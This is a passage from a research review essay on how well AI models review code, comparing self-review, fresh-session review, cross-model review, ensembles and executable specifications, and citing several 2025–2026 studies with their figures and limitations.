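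In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) moved a wrong claim from the model's own reasoning to a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory, without changing a character of the claim. The rate at which models openly rejected it rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, with significant increases in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, and neither did a general warning. When the researchers told one model that its previous thoughts might contain errors, its correction rate fell from 16.7 to 3.3 percent.

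Models in this experiment often worked out the right answer silently but did not correct the wrong claim. In code review that would count as a miss, because a review is useful only for the faults it reports. But the tasks were arithmetic and logic puzzles, with 30 problems in each combination, and the researchers left tests on code to future work. They also selected problems on which the models had failed to correct the claim when not asked to check, so the gains do not show how much a typical review would improve.

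Both experiments relied mainly on mistakes that the researchers had inserted. Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share that the models knew enough to catch. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because the prompt did not bring it out. If the same is true of code, a new conversation will help a model catch its own errors less than the results for inserted mistakes suggest.

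### Open review and pointed questions

The test that bears most directly on the second cause was self-published by a pseudonymous developer. In *The Bug That Shipped*, @KatanaLarp (2026) had five models write code for ten situations that often cause trouble in live services. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, all set to reason at length. Each model then reviewed its own code in the same session, in response to an open question such as "Any concerns?" The developer also asked questions that named a circumstance in which the code would fail.

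One task was to write a function that retries a failed request to an outside service, such as a payment provider. The models made it wait one second, then two, then four between attempts. If the service goes down, all the clients wait for the same intervals and tend to retry in waves, which can overload the service again. Adding a random amount to each wait prevents this. In open review, the models raised the problem between 4 and 63 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the developer asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the function at once, all five models described the failure and recommended the random delay.

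Another task was a scheduler that runs jobs such as processing payments. If a company runs two copies of the service, both carry out every job, so a customer can pay twice. Four models never mentioned this in open review, and the fifth did so 8 percent of the time. All five explained it when the question mentioned two copies. Across faults that depend on how a company runs the code, the developer reports a detection rate of 13 percent in open review and 100 percent with pointed questions. The models did much better on faults visible in the code itself, such as wrong logic.

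The test shows fairly convincingly that the models had relevant knowledge that their reviews left out. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because a question about 1,000 simultaneous clients reveals most of the answer: the person asking already suspects that the number matters. The article also reports no comparison with sound code. A model might describe the same failure when the function already includes the random delay, which would be a false alarm in a review.

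The open request did not specify the number of clients or copies. The developer concedes that a side project with ten users would not have these problems, so in some cases the code may have been adequate for what the prompt described. *Ingest*, a reader's published notes on the article, makes a similar point about the vague prompt and adds that one person designed the whole test and no one has independently replicated it.

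The test may also mix the second cause with the third. @KatanaLarp thinks a model is most likely to catch a fault when it reviews its code in the same session, because it still has the full context. The results of Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model is also most lenient then. One example is hard to assign to either cause. A model reviewed its own code for exporting a database table and praised it for reading the rows one at a time, but the code loaded the whole table into memory. The model misdescribed the code, which is a different failure from leaving something unsaid.

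The article also gives 3,000 trials in one place and more than 3,700 in another, perhaps because data collection was still going on. It does not explain how the developer decided which answers counted as catches, but refers readers to GitHub for the responses and scoring scripts. The percentages are one practitioner's observations, and detection rates may differ elsewhere.

In *Broken by Default* (2026), five models reviewed insecure code that they had written themselves and detected the flaw in 70 of 89 cases. Results ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. The models therefore had knowledge of most of the flaws but did not use it when writing the code. In the other 19 cases, they may have lacked the knowledge or again failed to use it.

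A general reminder to write secure code improved the results in that study by only 4 percentage points on average. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found a larger benefit from a general instruction, but an analysis that named the specific risk in the task helped even more. This analysis improved the results in all 18 combinations of model and programming language, and it helped most where the general instruction had helped least.

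A model can also reason about security in general terms and still write insecure code. *SecReason* (2026) examined the reasoning that accompanied insecure programs. On one benchmark, between 16.7 and 66.7 percent of these reasoning records, depending on the model, contained security terms. Like the experiments with instructions, this study covers writing code rather than reviewing it. Together, the results suggest that a pointed question works by directing the model to a particular risk, which a request for more care does not do.

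### What a new conversation can remove

In a fresh-session review, the model that wrote the code reviews it in a new conversation that does not include the coding session. This removes most of the third cause, since it is essentially the baseline in which GPT-5's ratings best separated its good patches from its bad ones. A developer who types "now check your work" at the end of a coding session does not get this benefit, but that request is easier to set up and can be cheaper, because the provider can reuse the processing it has already done on the conversation.

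Some leniency may remain after the move, as it did in the medical-image experiment in *Verification Mirage*. However, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted program-verified fixes to their own drafts, and found little sign that they did. Authorship may matter less once something outside the model has demonstrated the fault.

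Starting a new conversation cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. If the model learned from its training data that an unsafe way of reserving memory is normal, it will have the same training in the new conversation. Repeating an open request there also doesn't direct the model to problems the request leaves out, such as double clicks or two copies of a service. Teams can add specific questions to their standing review instructions, and OpenAI's test of written rules suggests that this can help. But somebody still has to know which questions to ask, and a developer who thinks to ask about 1,000 clients might have added the random delay without any review.

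Moving the code also leaves behind the rest of the first conversation, including the request, unless someone copies it across. The move therefore helps only if the reduced leniency outweighs the lost context. Khullar and colleagues can't settle this, because they measured ratings of single patches, not the faults that a full review reports. Song's comparison of same-session and fresh-session review addresses it more directly.

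## What a review by a different model adds

Moving code to a new conversation changes the reviewing model's context but not its training. The usual advice is therefore to get a cross-model review, in which a different model from the one that wrote the code checks it, preferably one from another company. GitHub offers this as an experimental feature called Rubber Duck in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent. When a developer works with a Claude model, one of OpenAI's GPT models checks Claude's plans and code. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, in which Claude checks a GPT model.

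GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". It tested the idea on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7 percent of the gap between Sonnet and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the review caught a loop that overwrote the same entry on every pass, which would have dropped three of four search filters without an error message. But GitHub sells the product it tested, and its announcement gives no result for a second Claude model as the reviewer, so the gain could come from any second review or from GPT-5.4 being better at programming than Sonnet.

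### An experiment with ten kinds of review

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song compared review by a different model with several kinds of review by the model that wrote the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten technical tutorials, ten scripts for talks and ten pieces of code, such as a function that counts business days. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions.

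Claude reviewed the work in four ways: in the original conversation, in a second pass in that same conversation, in a new session with the original request, and in a new session with only the work. The last is the fresh-session review in the results below. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed the work with and without the request. Running each of these ten kinds of review three times on each of 30 pieces of work took 900 sessions.

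A program then matched the reported problems to the planted errors. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, if a review reports ten problems and two of them are among the five planted errors, its precision is 20 percent, its recall is 40 percent and its F1 is 27 percent. F1 stays close to the lower of the two figures. A reviewer that flagged nearly everything might reach 100 percent recall, but at 5 percent precision its F1 would be below 10 percent.

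| Reviewer | Material | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Work and request | 32.3 | 28.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 32.1 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 28.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| Claude, original session | Whole conversation | 27.1 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 27.0 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
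| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work and request | 26.8 | 30.6 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and request | 24.0 | 35.1 | 20.0 |
| Claude, new session | Work and request | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude, second pass | Whole conversation | 21.7 | 21.0 | 22.7 |

(Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

The best cross-model reviewer scored 32.3 percent and fresh-session review scored 28.6 percent. The difference is not statistically significant, though that doesn't show that the two are equally good. Only the second pass in the original conversation differed significantly from fresh-session review, and it did worse.

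Fresh-session review scored only 1.5 points higher than a single review in the original conversation, again not a significant difference. The earlier paper *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) had reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, but its corrected version attributes that advantage to the first of three runs. The reviewer in the fresh session also didn't see the request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reduced leniency from that of lost context.

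On code alone, fresh-session review had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 with the request (40.7 percent against 37.2 percent). GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in the code (40.0 percent against 36.7 percent), but a smaller share of its reports matched a planted error (35.6 percent against 46.9 percent). On the tutorials, all six kinds of cross-model review beat all four kinds of review by Claude. Song suggests that Claude may understand its own programming patterns better than another model does, but this is a conjecture, and the code results come from ten files with 50 errors.

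Without the request, GPT-5.4's F1 fell by about 7 points on code, to 29.8 percent, and by about 1 point on the tutorials, but it rose by about 10 points on the scripts for talks, so the overall score hardly changed. Song did not test these differences for significance. An outside reviewer may benefit from being told what the code is for, but that would not explain the rise on the scripts.

### How far the reviews overlap

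Two reviewers with the same F1 may find the same errors or different ones. To measure the overlap, Song compared the first run of fresh-session review by Claude with the first run of review by GPT-5.4 without the request. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 percent. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found significantly fewer errors: 64, or 42.7 percent.

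The same numbers show that the two models' misses overlapped more than independent misses would. Of the 150 errors, Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86 / 150), but they both missed 65. The greatest possible overlap was 86, which would have occurred if GPT-5.4 had found everything that Claude found, so the result lies about a third of the way from independence to that maximum. As a share of all errors, 43.3 percent escaped both reviews, compared with the 35.9 percent that independence predicts, and the 7.4-point difference is the covariance. Differences in difficulty between the 30 pieces of work don't fully explain the extra overlap, because the overlap also exceeded what independence would predict within each piece.

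GPT-5.4 was still useful as a second reviewer, finding 29 of the 94 errors that Claude had missed. But it missed 69 percent of those 94, compared with 57 percent of all errors. A team that relied on GPT-5.4's overall detection rate would expect it to find about 40 of the 94.

Some of the benefit probably comes from GPT-5.4's ability, since the other two runs of fresh-session review found only 37 and 29 errors. On the 29 pieces of work where no session failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, which is not a significant difference. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the number of errors found in the full set from 85 to 87.

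Across all the runs, Song also calculated what share of the errors found by at least one of two reviews were found by both. This share averaged 60 percent for Claude in the original conversation and Claude in a fresh session, 52 percent for Claude in two fresh sessions, 46 percent for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37 percent for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Starting a new conversation made no clear difference to which errors Claude found, while switching to a new model made some difference. Overlap can also be low because one reviewer finds fewer errors, which may explain the figure for Flash.

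These results need more caution than most. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Song excluded one run of original-session review because 92 percent of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and no raw output survives for Claude's other reviews. The matching program can credit a finding for naming the right line even if it describes the wrong problem, and it counts a real defect that nobody planted as a false alarm. It also compares the wording of each finding with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have undercounted what Claude found.

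The main obstacle to drawing conclusions about blind spots is that the errors were planted and may differ from those Claude makes without noticing. The 65 errors that escaped both reviews are therefore not joint misses in the strict sense. If Claude's real errors come from its own misconceptions, the experiment could also understate the value of a review by a different model. Song made a partial check on ReaLMistake, an older public dataset in which the models' errors were their own. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of faulty answers detected by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. This check doesn't settle the question either, because the answers came from GPT-4 and Llama 2 and the tasks differed from code review.

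### A different reviewer or a better one

The experiment by Xiang and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed its own drafts and the other's, gives a clearer test. The numbers of correct programs, out of 116, were:

| Writing model | No review | Review by Claude | Review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 106 | 106 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 | 98 |

Claude was the better reviewer of both models' drafts. Its review raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6 to 89.7 percent, a larger gain than GPT-5.5 achieved by reviewing its own drafts. GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's rate from 91.4 to 82.8 percent, and no pairing beat Claude working alone.

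Adding up the table's results for each kind of pairing partly separates the effect of using a different reviewer from the effect of the models' ability, because each model writes once and reviews once in both kinds. The two cross-model pairings produced 200 correct programs out of 232, and the two same-model pairings produced 204. By this count, using a different model as the reviewer brought no advantage in itself. Cross-model reviewers repaired more of the 43 wrong drafts, 29 compared with 24, but they also broke 18 correct programs, compared with 9 when the models reviewed their own work.

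Most of that damage came from GPT-5.5, which repaired 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13. In one case it replaced a working method for calculating a running median with one that failed the tests. The reviewers had to return a complete program, which may have encouraged rewriting. The result is more relevant to setups in which an agent automatically applies the reviewer's suggestions than to ordinary code review, where the reviewing model leaves a comment that the author can ignore. Xiang and colleagues propose asking the reviewer to decide first whether the code needs any change.

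*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested a much larger set of models, and its results better support the usual advice. It measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a checking model accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers it receives. If a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and 75 percent of the answers that pass the check are correct, the gain is 15 points. The gain was largest when the checker came from another model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. It also shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, as we would expect if similar models share misconceptions.

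But none of those tasks involved code, and ability may have affected this result too. A strong model has fewer wrong answers to reject when it checks its own work than when it checks a weaker model's. Strong models may also have checked their work already. The researchers looked for phrases such as "let me check" in the models' solutions, and found them in 96 percent of those by Qwen3 but only 1 to 2 percent of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Xiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Claude gained nothing from reviewing itself. It averaged 86 seconds per problem, more than twice as long as GPT-5.5, and may have used some of that time to catch errors that a second look would have found.

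### False alarms from an outside reviewer

A different model can also lack knowledge that the writing model has. In Song's experiment, the cross-model reviewers reported 1,995 problems that matched no planted error. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of these to the reviewer's own training, including 136 where the reviewer objected that a tool or feature did not exist. Song did not check the keyword labels by hand, so the count is approximate. Suppose the shop's refund code uses a function added to a payment library last month. A reviewing model whose training ended earlier might report that the function does not exist, and a developer would have to look it up.

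Severity ratings from the cross-model reviewers were also less useful for telling correct findings from false alarms. Claude marked 54.5 percent of its correct findings as major or critical, but only 28.2 percent of its false alarms. The cross-model reviewers gave those ratings to 70.0 percent of their correct findings and 54.7 percent of their false alarms. A developer who read only the cross-model reviewers' most serious findings would still see many false alarms, although some of these may have been real defects that nobody had planted.

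False alarms are common in AI review. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judged that correct programs failed their stated requirements, and that more elaborate instructions could make them more critical of correct code. A team that tells a second reviewer to be thorough may therefore catch more errors but also spend more time on code that was already correct.

### Reviews of real pull requests

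The experiments above used short programs or planted errors. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on defects that had reached real projects. They started from bug reports in open-source Python software and traced the faulty lines to the pull requests that introduced them. Their main test set has 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. Four models reviewed every pull request, both in a single attempt and after criticising and revising their own reviews. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, also reviewed them. Three other models then judged whether any comment identified the defect.

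The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, found about a third of all the defects and 46 and 49 percent of the most severe ones. The researchers had used a model to remove defects that a reader could not infer from the code, so a lack of outside information should not be the main reason for the misses. Revising the review helped every model, by 3 to 13 points depending on the model and the judge. So a second look can help when a model criticises its own review, even though Claude's second pass in Song's experiment scored worse than a fresh session.

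Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1 percent of the known defects, although the judges considered 78 percent of its comments useful. A developer who sees mostly sensible comments could easily assume the reviewer is catching the serious errors. The judges are a weakness of the study because they disagreed about absolute levels, and the Claude judge matched the majority of three human developers on only 72 percent of the comments they checked. But that much uncertainty is unlikely to explain the gap between 8 and 78 percent.

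Changing the model can change the balance between recall and false alarms. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), a paper by the makers of a review tool, reports that Anthropic's agent Claude Code found 23 to 29 percent of the known issues (its recall) when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max. Of its comments, 7 to 8 percent matched a known issue (its precision), so a developer would read about thirteen comments for each match. With Claude Opus 4.8, recall fell to 13 percent and precision rose to 16 percent. The makers' own tool had a recall of 12 to 20 percent and a precision of 25 to 38 percent, but the makers have an interest in that comparison. A comment that matches no known issue may also still be correct.

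Neither study varies who wrote the code, so neither can show whether a different model would catch more than the one that wrote it. The public records that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected include both author and reviewer. Three of the four products that both write and review code left 58 to 65 percent more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on those from others. We would expect fewer comments if the products reviewed their own code less thoroughly. But a few pull requests with many comments account for most of the difference, and the code changes may not be comparable. The records also don't show which models the products used or which defects they missed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose an experiment that would place known defects in realistic pull requests and compare reviews by the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one.

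### When several models agree

A team could use more than two models and trust whatever most of them agree on, but the models might share an error. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) tested ten small, openly available models from five families. Each model wrote ten candidate solutions to each problem. The researchers then used various rules to choose ten of the 100 candidates, and counted a problem as solved if any of the ten passed its tests.

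In one set of 525 real bugs in Java projects, the best single model fixed 112 and the ten models between them fixed 205, so the models had different strengths. Choosing the candidate fixes whose text most resembled the others solved only 25 bugs. Taking the first candidate from each model solved 97, and choosing a set of fixes that differed as much as possible from each other solved 164. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the failure of the first rule the "popularity trap", because the models often produced similar programs that were wrong in the same way.

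The comparison probably exaggerates how often the majority is wrong. The ten most similar candidates may be near-copies, and so little more than one attempt, while ten different candidates provide ten ideas to test. Similar text is also weak evidence that two programs do the same thing. Mahmud, Duan and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles*, also compared how the candidates behaved when run, and chose the program that agreed most with the rest. Using only free models, their method solved 80.5 and 41.6 percent of the problems in two test sets, close to the 83.5 and 43.4 percent for GPT-4o, the best single model they tried.

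Agreement in behaviour is therefore some evidence that a program is right, unless most of the models share a misconception. The diverse selection did well because tests with known answers could identify the correct candidate, even if only one model had produced it. Developers can also use tests to resolve disagreements between reviewers. If one of three reviewers reports that double-clicking the refund button pays the customer twice, a majority vote would discard the finding, but a developer can check it by clicking twice.

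## Why a reviewer cannot see a rule that nobody stated

A developer who clicks the refund button twice and sees two payments knows that the code is wrong, because no shop wants to pay a customer twice. The missing second approval is harder to confirm as a fault. A developer who refunds €900 and sees the money go out at once can't tell from this alone whether the code is wrong, because that depends on the shop's agreement with its auditors, which isn't in the code.

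### What the code alone can show

Suppose another shop runs the same refund code but has no such agreement. The code is faulty in the first shop and correct in the other. A reviewer with only the code has no basis for treating the two cases differently. It either reports no problem and misses the fault in the first shop, or flags the missing second approval and raises a false alarm in the other shop. A different model would face the same choice, and so would a human expert who had never worked at either shop.

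Such a reviewer can still check whether the code is consistent with itself and with common practice. It might notice that one function sends an amount in euros while another expects cents. Even that becomes difficult with poor context. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, found that when an automatic search gave them irrelevant parts of the project, they reliably caught only problems visible in the diff, such as spelling errors and breaches of style.

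O'Reilly's *AI Code Review Only Catches Half of Your Bugs* gives an everyday example. A developer in Brooklyn had Claude Code build an app that told him when to leave home for his bus. The app ran and predicted the arrival correctly, but for buses going the other way, because the AI had picked the wrong stop. Nothing in the code marks one stop as right and the other as wrong. (The "half" in the title comes from older estimates about security defects and conventional analysis tools, so it is not a measurement of AI review.)

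Some rules are in the system but easy to overlook. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved a company's old software to a new codebase. It kept the rules that the old code stated as explicit checks but dropped others that depended on optional parameters or settings. One dropped rule stopped users from deleting certain codes and depended partly on a value that the old program loaded from its database at startup. Agents have similar trouble with permissions. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), agents most often missed a security flaw because they failed to work out who should be denied access to what.

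Published rules, such as tax brackets, are a middle case between the rules in the code and the rules in a company's private agreements. A model may have learned them in training, and if so, it can apply them when reviewing code even if nobody mentions them.

### Testing reviewers on published rules

Zietsman (2026) tested this in three small experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate*, which also predicts that two models from one family will miss nearly the same errors. Each experiment used five Python functions, each with one planted bug. AI models reviewed every function five times without a specification. For comparison, Zietsman tested each function against a scenario describing its correct behaviour.

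The scenarios came from behaviour-driven development, a practice in which a team describes what the software must do through concrete examples. For the refund rule, one might be:

> Given an order of €900
> When an employee refunds it
> Then the shop holds the refund until a second employee approves it

A programmer connects each line of the scenario to code that carries out that step on the real program. A tool can then run the scenario as a test. This makes the scenario an executable specification, which a computer can check without relying on anyone's opinion.

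The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year calculation that ignored the rule for century years. Claude found all five bugs in every run. This result went against Zietsman's hypothesis, which he then narrowed to rules that models are less likely to know.

The second used conventions from particular fields. Claude always caught three of the five bugs, including a tax function that applied one flat rate instead of a rate for each bracket. Zietsman thinks that all three left clues in the code. In four runs out of five, Claude caught a function that calculated a start-up's share options from the company's value after an investment instead of before it. It never caught the last bug, in a function that estimated an interest rate by drawing a straight line between two known ones. Bond markets conventionally interpolate on a logarithmic scale. In all five runs, Claude questioned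 whether the inputs were sorted but declared the code correct.

Each function in this experiment had a docstring, a short description that programmers put at the top of a function. In the first version, the docstrings accidentally stated the conventions, so Claude could find the bugs by comparing the code with its docstring. Zietsman noticed this, replaced the docstrings with neutral ones and repeated the test. The original docstrings had worked as specifications. That may not happen with AI-written code, because the model that writes the code usually writes the docstring too. If it uses the wrong rule, the docstring will match the faulty code.

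The third experiment compared four reviewers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini, and Amazon Q, which runs on an older Claude model. Each number is how many of five runs found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Boundary of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
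| Which medical codes can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identity number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped two values and gave jets 45 minutes of reserve fuel instead of 30, and piston aircraft 30 instead of 45. Three reviewers missed the swap, and in all five runs Claude stated the wrong values as the official rule. A developer who asked Claude for a second opinion would have become more confident that the wrong values were correct. Gemini caught the swap every time, so a reviewer from another company can help when the rule is public and that reviewer happens to apply it.

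No reviewer noticed that a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, cannot be a patient's main diagnosis. Zietsman concludes that the rule was absent from the training of every model tested. That goes further than the evidence, since Zietsman did not ask the models directly about diagnosis codes, and the models in @KatanaLarp's test failed to mention problems that they could explain when asked directly.

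Small clues changed the results considerably. Amazon Q found the gas-day bug in all five runs when the file contained an unused line that loaded a tool for time calculations, but in only two runs after Zietsman removed that line. Gemini at first opened the specification files on Zietsman's computer before answering, so he repeated its reviews without access to those files.

The scenarios caught every bug, but that was almost certain because whoever planted the bugs knew where they were, and a scenario that states the right answer for the faulty case has to fail. A team writing scenarios for an unfinished program doesn't have that knowledge. The experiments contained no correct functions, so they can't show how often the reviewers would have objected to correct code. Each experiment had five functions, so one unusual function can change the results, and the 20 failures on the diagnosis rule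 all concern a single bug. Zietsman calls the evidence directional and discloses that Claude proposed the design of the experiments.

He regrets that nobody can publicly test the most important case, a rule that exists only in a company's internal documents. The comparison of the two shops makes that test less necessary. A reviewer can only guess at such a rule, however much it has learned.

### What happens when the reviewer has the rule

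A stated rule makes some errors easy to see. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent was supposed to follow a company policy of ordering only from American vendors, but it wrote code that judged vendors by their names instead of their addresses. A reviewer who knows the policy can see that a foreign supplier with an American-sounding name would get through. Without the policy, a reviewer might take the name check for an odd but deliberate filter.

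A model can also make mistakes when it compares code with a stated rule. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models short programming tasks with correct solutions and asked whether each solution met its description. On HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, GPT-4o recognised 52.4 percent of the correct programs. That figure fell to 22.0 percent when it also had to explain its verdict, and to 11.0 percent when it had to supply a corrected program for anything it rejected. The rates for the other two models fell much less, from 78.0 to 67.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 59.1 to 53.0 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

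That study contained no faulty programs, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored perfectly. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the same researchers added a faulty version of every program and tested five models. The table gives the percentage of correct HumanEval programs that each model wrongly rejected.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
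|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

Every model rejected more correct programs under the longest prompt than under the shortest, although the number did not rise at every step. The longest prompt also reduced the number of faulty programs they accepted. The trade-off was poor for GPT-4o, which wrongly accepted four fewer faulty programs but wrongly rejected 77 more correct ones. A team might still accept that for code controlling a medical device, but probably not for a settings page.

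The exact rates varied between the two studies. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 47.6 percent of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26.2 percent in the second. The models are also older than the ones teams now use for review. Some rejections may have been reasonable, since a short description can allow more than one reading and the official solution follows only one.

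Length alone doesn't explain why the longer prompts did worse. Jin and Chen also tried one prompt that made the model list the description's requirements and check the code against each, and another that made it describe the required and actual behaviour separately before comparing them. These improved the results in 14 of 18 combinations of model, prompt and problem set, and the second raised GPT-4o's recognition rate on HumanEval to 85.4 percent. Jin and Chen blame the request for a fix, which may lead a model to assume that something needs fixing. That can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o's rate had already dropped sharply when it only had to explain its verdict. The order may also matter, since the better prompts put the analysis before the verdict and the others put it after.

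When the models rejected correct code, they gave reasons like those of a reviewer who has no specification. In nearly half of the 4,190 explanations, they claimed that the logic was faulty, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14.1 percent, they relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description, so supplying some rules doesn't stop a model from inventing others. In the refund example, a reviewer might reject the code because it doesn't email the customer, although nobody asked for an email.

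Running the code helps to expose such inventions. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, the researchers ran both versions on tests and overruled the rejection if the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse. The five models' average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8 to 16.3 percent, while the number of faulty programs accepted rose slightly. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which the correct programs pass by design, and a team with tests that good would have less need to ask a model whether the code was right.

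Models can also be too lenient when they have a precise rule. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked 14 models whether programs satisfied formal properties, such as always terminating. The models missed 1,069 violations, most often because they failed to consider the input that caused the violation, and raised 148 false alarms. These properties are very different from business rules, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI reviewers are generally too strict.

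### Review against a company's own rules

The evidence from industry is about whether developers accept the reviewer's comments. At HiThink Research, a company in Hangzhou, experienced developers wrote 140 rules for their Java code covering style, security, performance and business logic. *SGCR* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI reviewer that used these rules with the same model working without them on a live project. Developers adopted 42 percent of the suggestions from the reviewer with the rules (117 of 279) and 22 percent of those from the reviewer without them (55 of 248).

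The paper presents this as a 90.9 percent improvement, which is the relative difference between the two rounded adoption rates. It does not mean that the reviewer found 90.9 percent more defects. The study has no count of the defects in the code, so it can't show how many either reviewer missed. Developers may also be more willing to accept a comment that cites a company rule, whether or not it prevents a failure. And since the paper does not separate business rules from style rules, the gain could come largely from style rules.

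One part of the system gives the model the rules and asks it to check the code against them, splitting long lists so that the model doesn't overlook the early entries. Wang and colleagues worried that this could turn review into a checklist exercise, so in another part the model first looks for possible problems without seeing the rules, then checks them against the relevant rules. The adoption rate was 37 percent with only the first part and 29 percent with only the second. Stating the rules at the outset seems to have contributed most, which fits OpenAI's finding that written rules greatly increased the share of violations its reviewer reported.

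### Writing the specification first

Zietsman proposes that teams write executable specifications before the code and use them to check its behaviour. AI review would then focus on the structure of the codebase. For example, it might point out a half-finished move from one login system to another, and a person would decide what to do about it.

The case for scenarios is strong when a team can state the behaviour in advance. The €900 scenario fails on the faulty refund code whichever model wrote it and whatever that model learned in training. If an agent tidies the code six months later and removes the approval check because it looks redundant, the scenario fails again, whereas a reviewing model might not notice.

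But scenarios cover only what someone thought to include. They are also poor at catching faults that appear only under real conditions, such as a partial network failure. And if the shop's manager misremembers the limit as €5,000, the wrong code will pass the scenario every time. Zietsman accepts that no automatic check can catch a mistaken specification, and leaves such mistakes to user testing and to observing the software in use.

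An unstated rule has to come from someone who knows it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader might expect 1, 2, 3, 4, and another might expect 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. Only the person who made the request can say which is right. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop at Microsoft Research, has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user to approve or reject the results. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent with TiCoder.

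This lets people who can't write a specification recognise a good example of one. But the study was small and used benchmark problems, and the method depends on candidate programs producing different results. If every candidate pays out a €900 refund immediately, the results match and the system doesn't ask about the refund. A rule that all the candidates lack would go unnoticed, much as it would in a review by several models.

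Project records can supply some of the missing rules. The O'Reilly article describes a tool that derived requirements from old user complaints about Gson, a widely used Google library for reading and writing data. The article's author has applied for a patent on parts of the method. Using those requirements, the tool found that Gson accepted data with a repeated label if the first value was empty, and Gson's maintainers merged the fix. In this case the intended behaviour was public, spread over discussions going back to 2016. A similar search for the refund rule would have to include the correspondence with the auditors.

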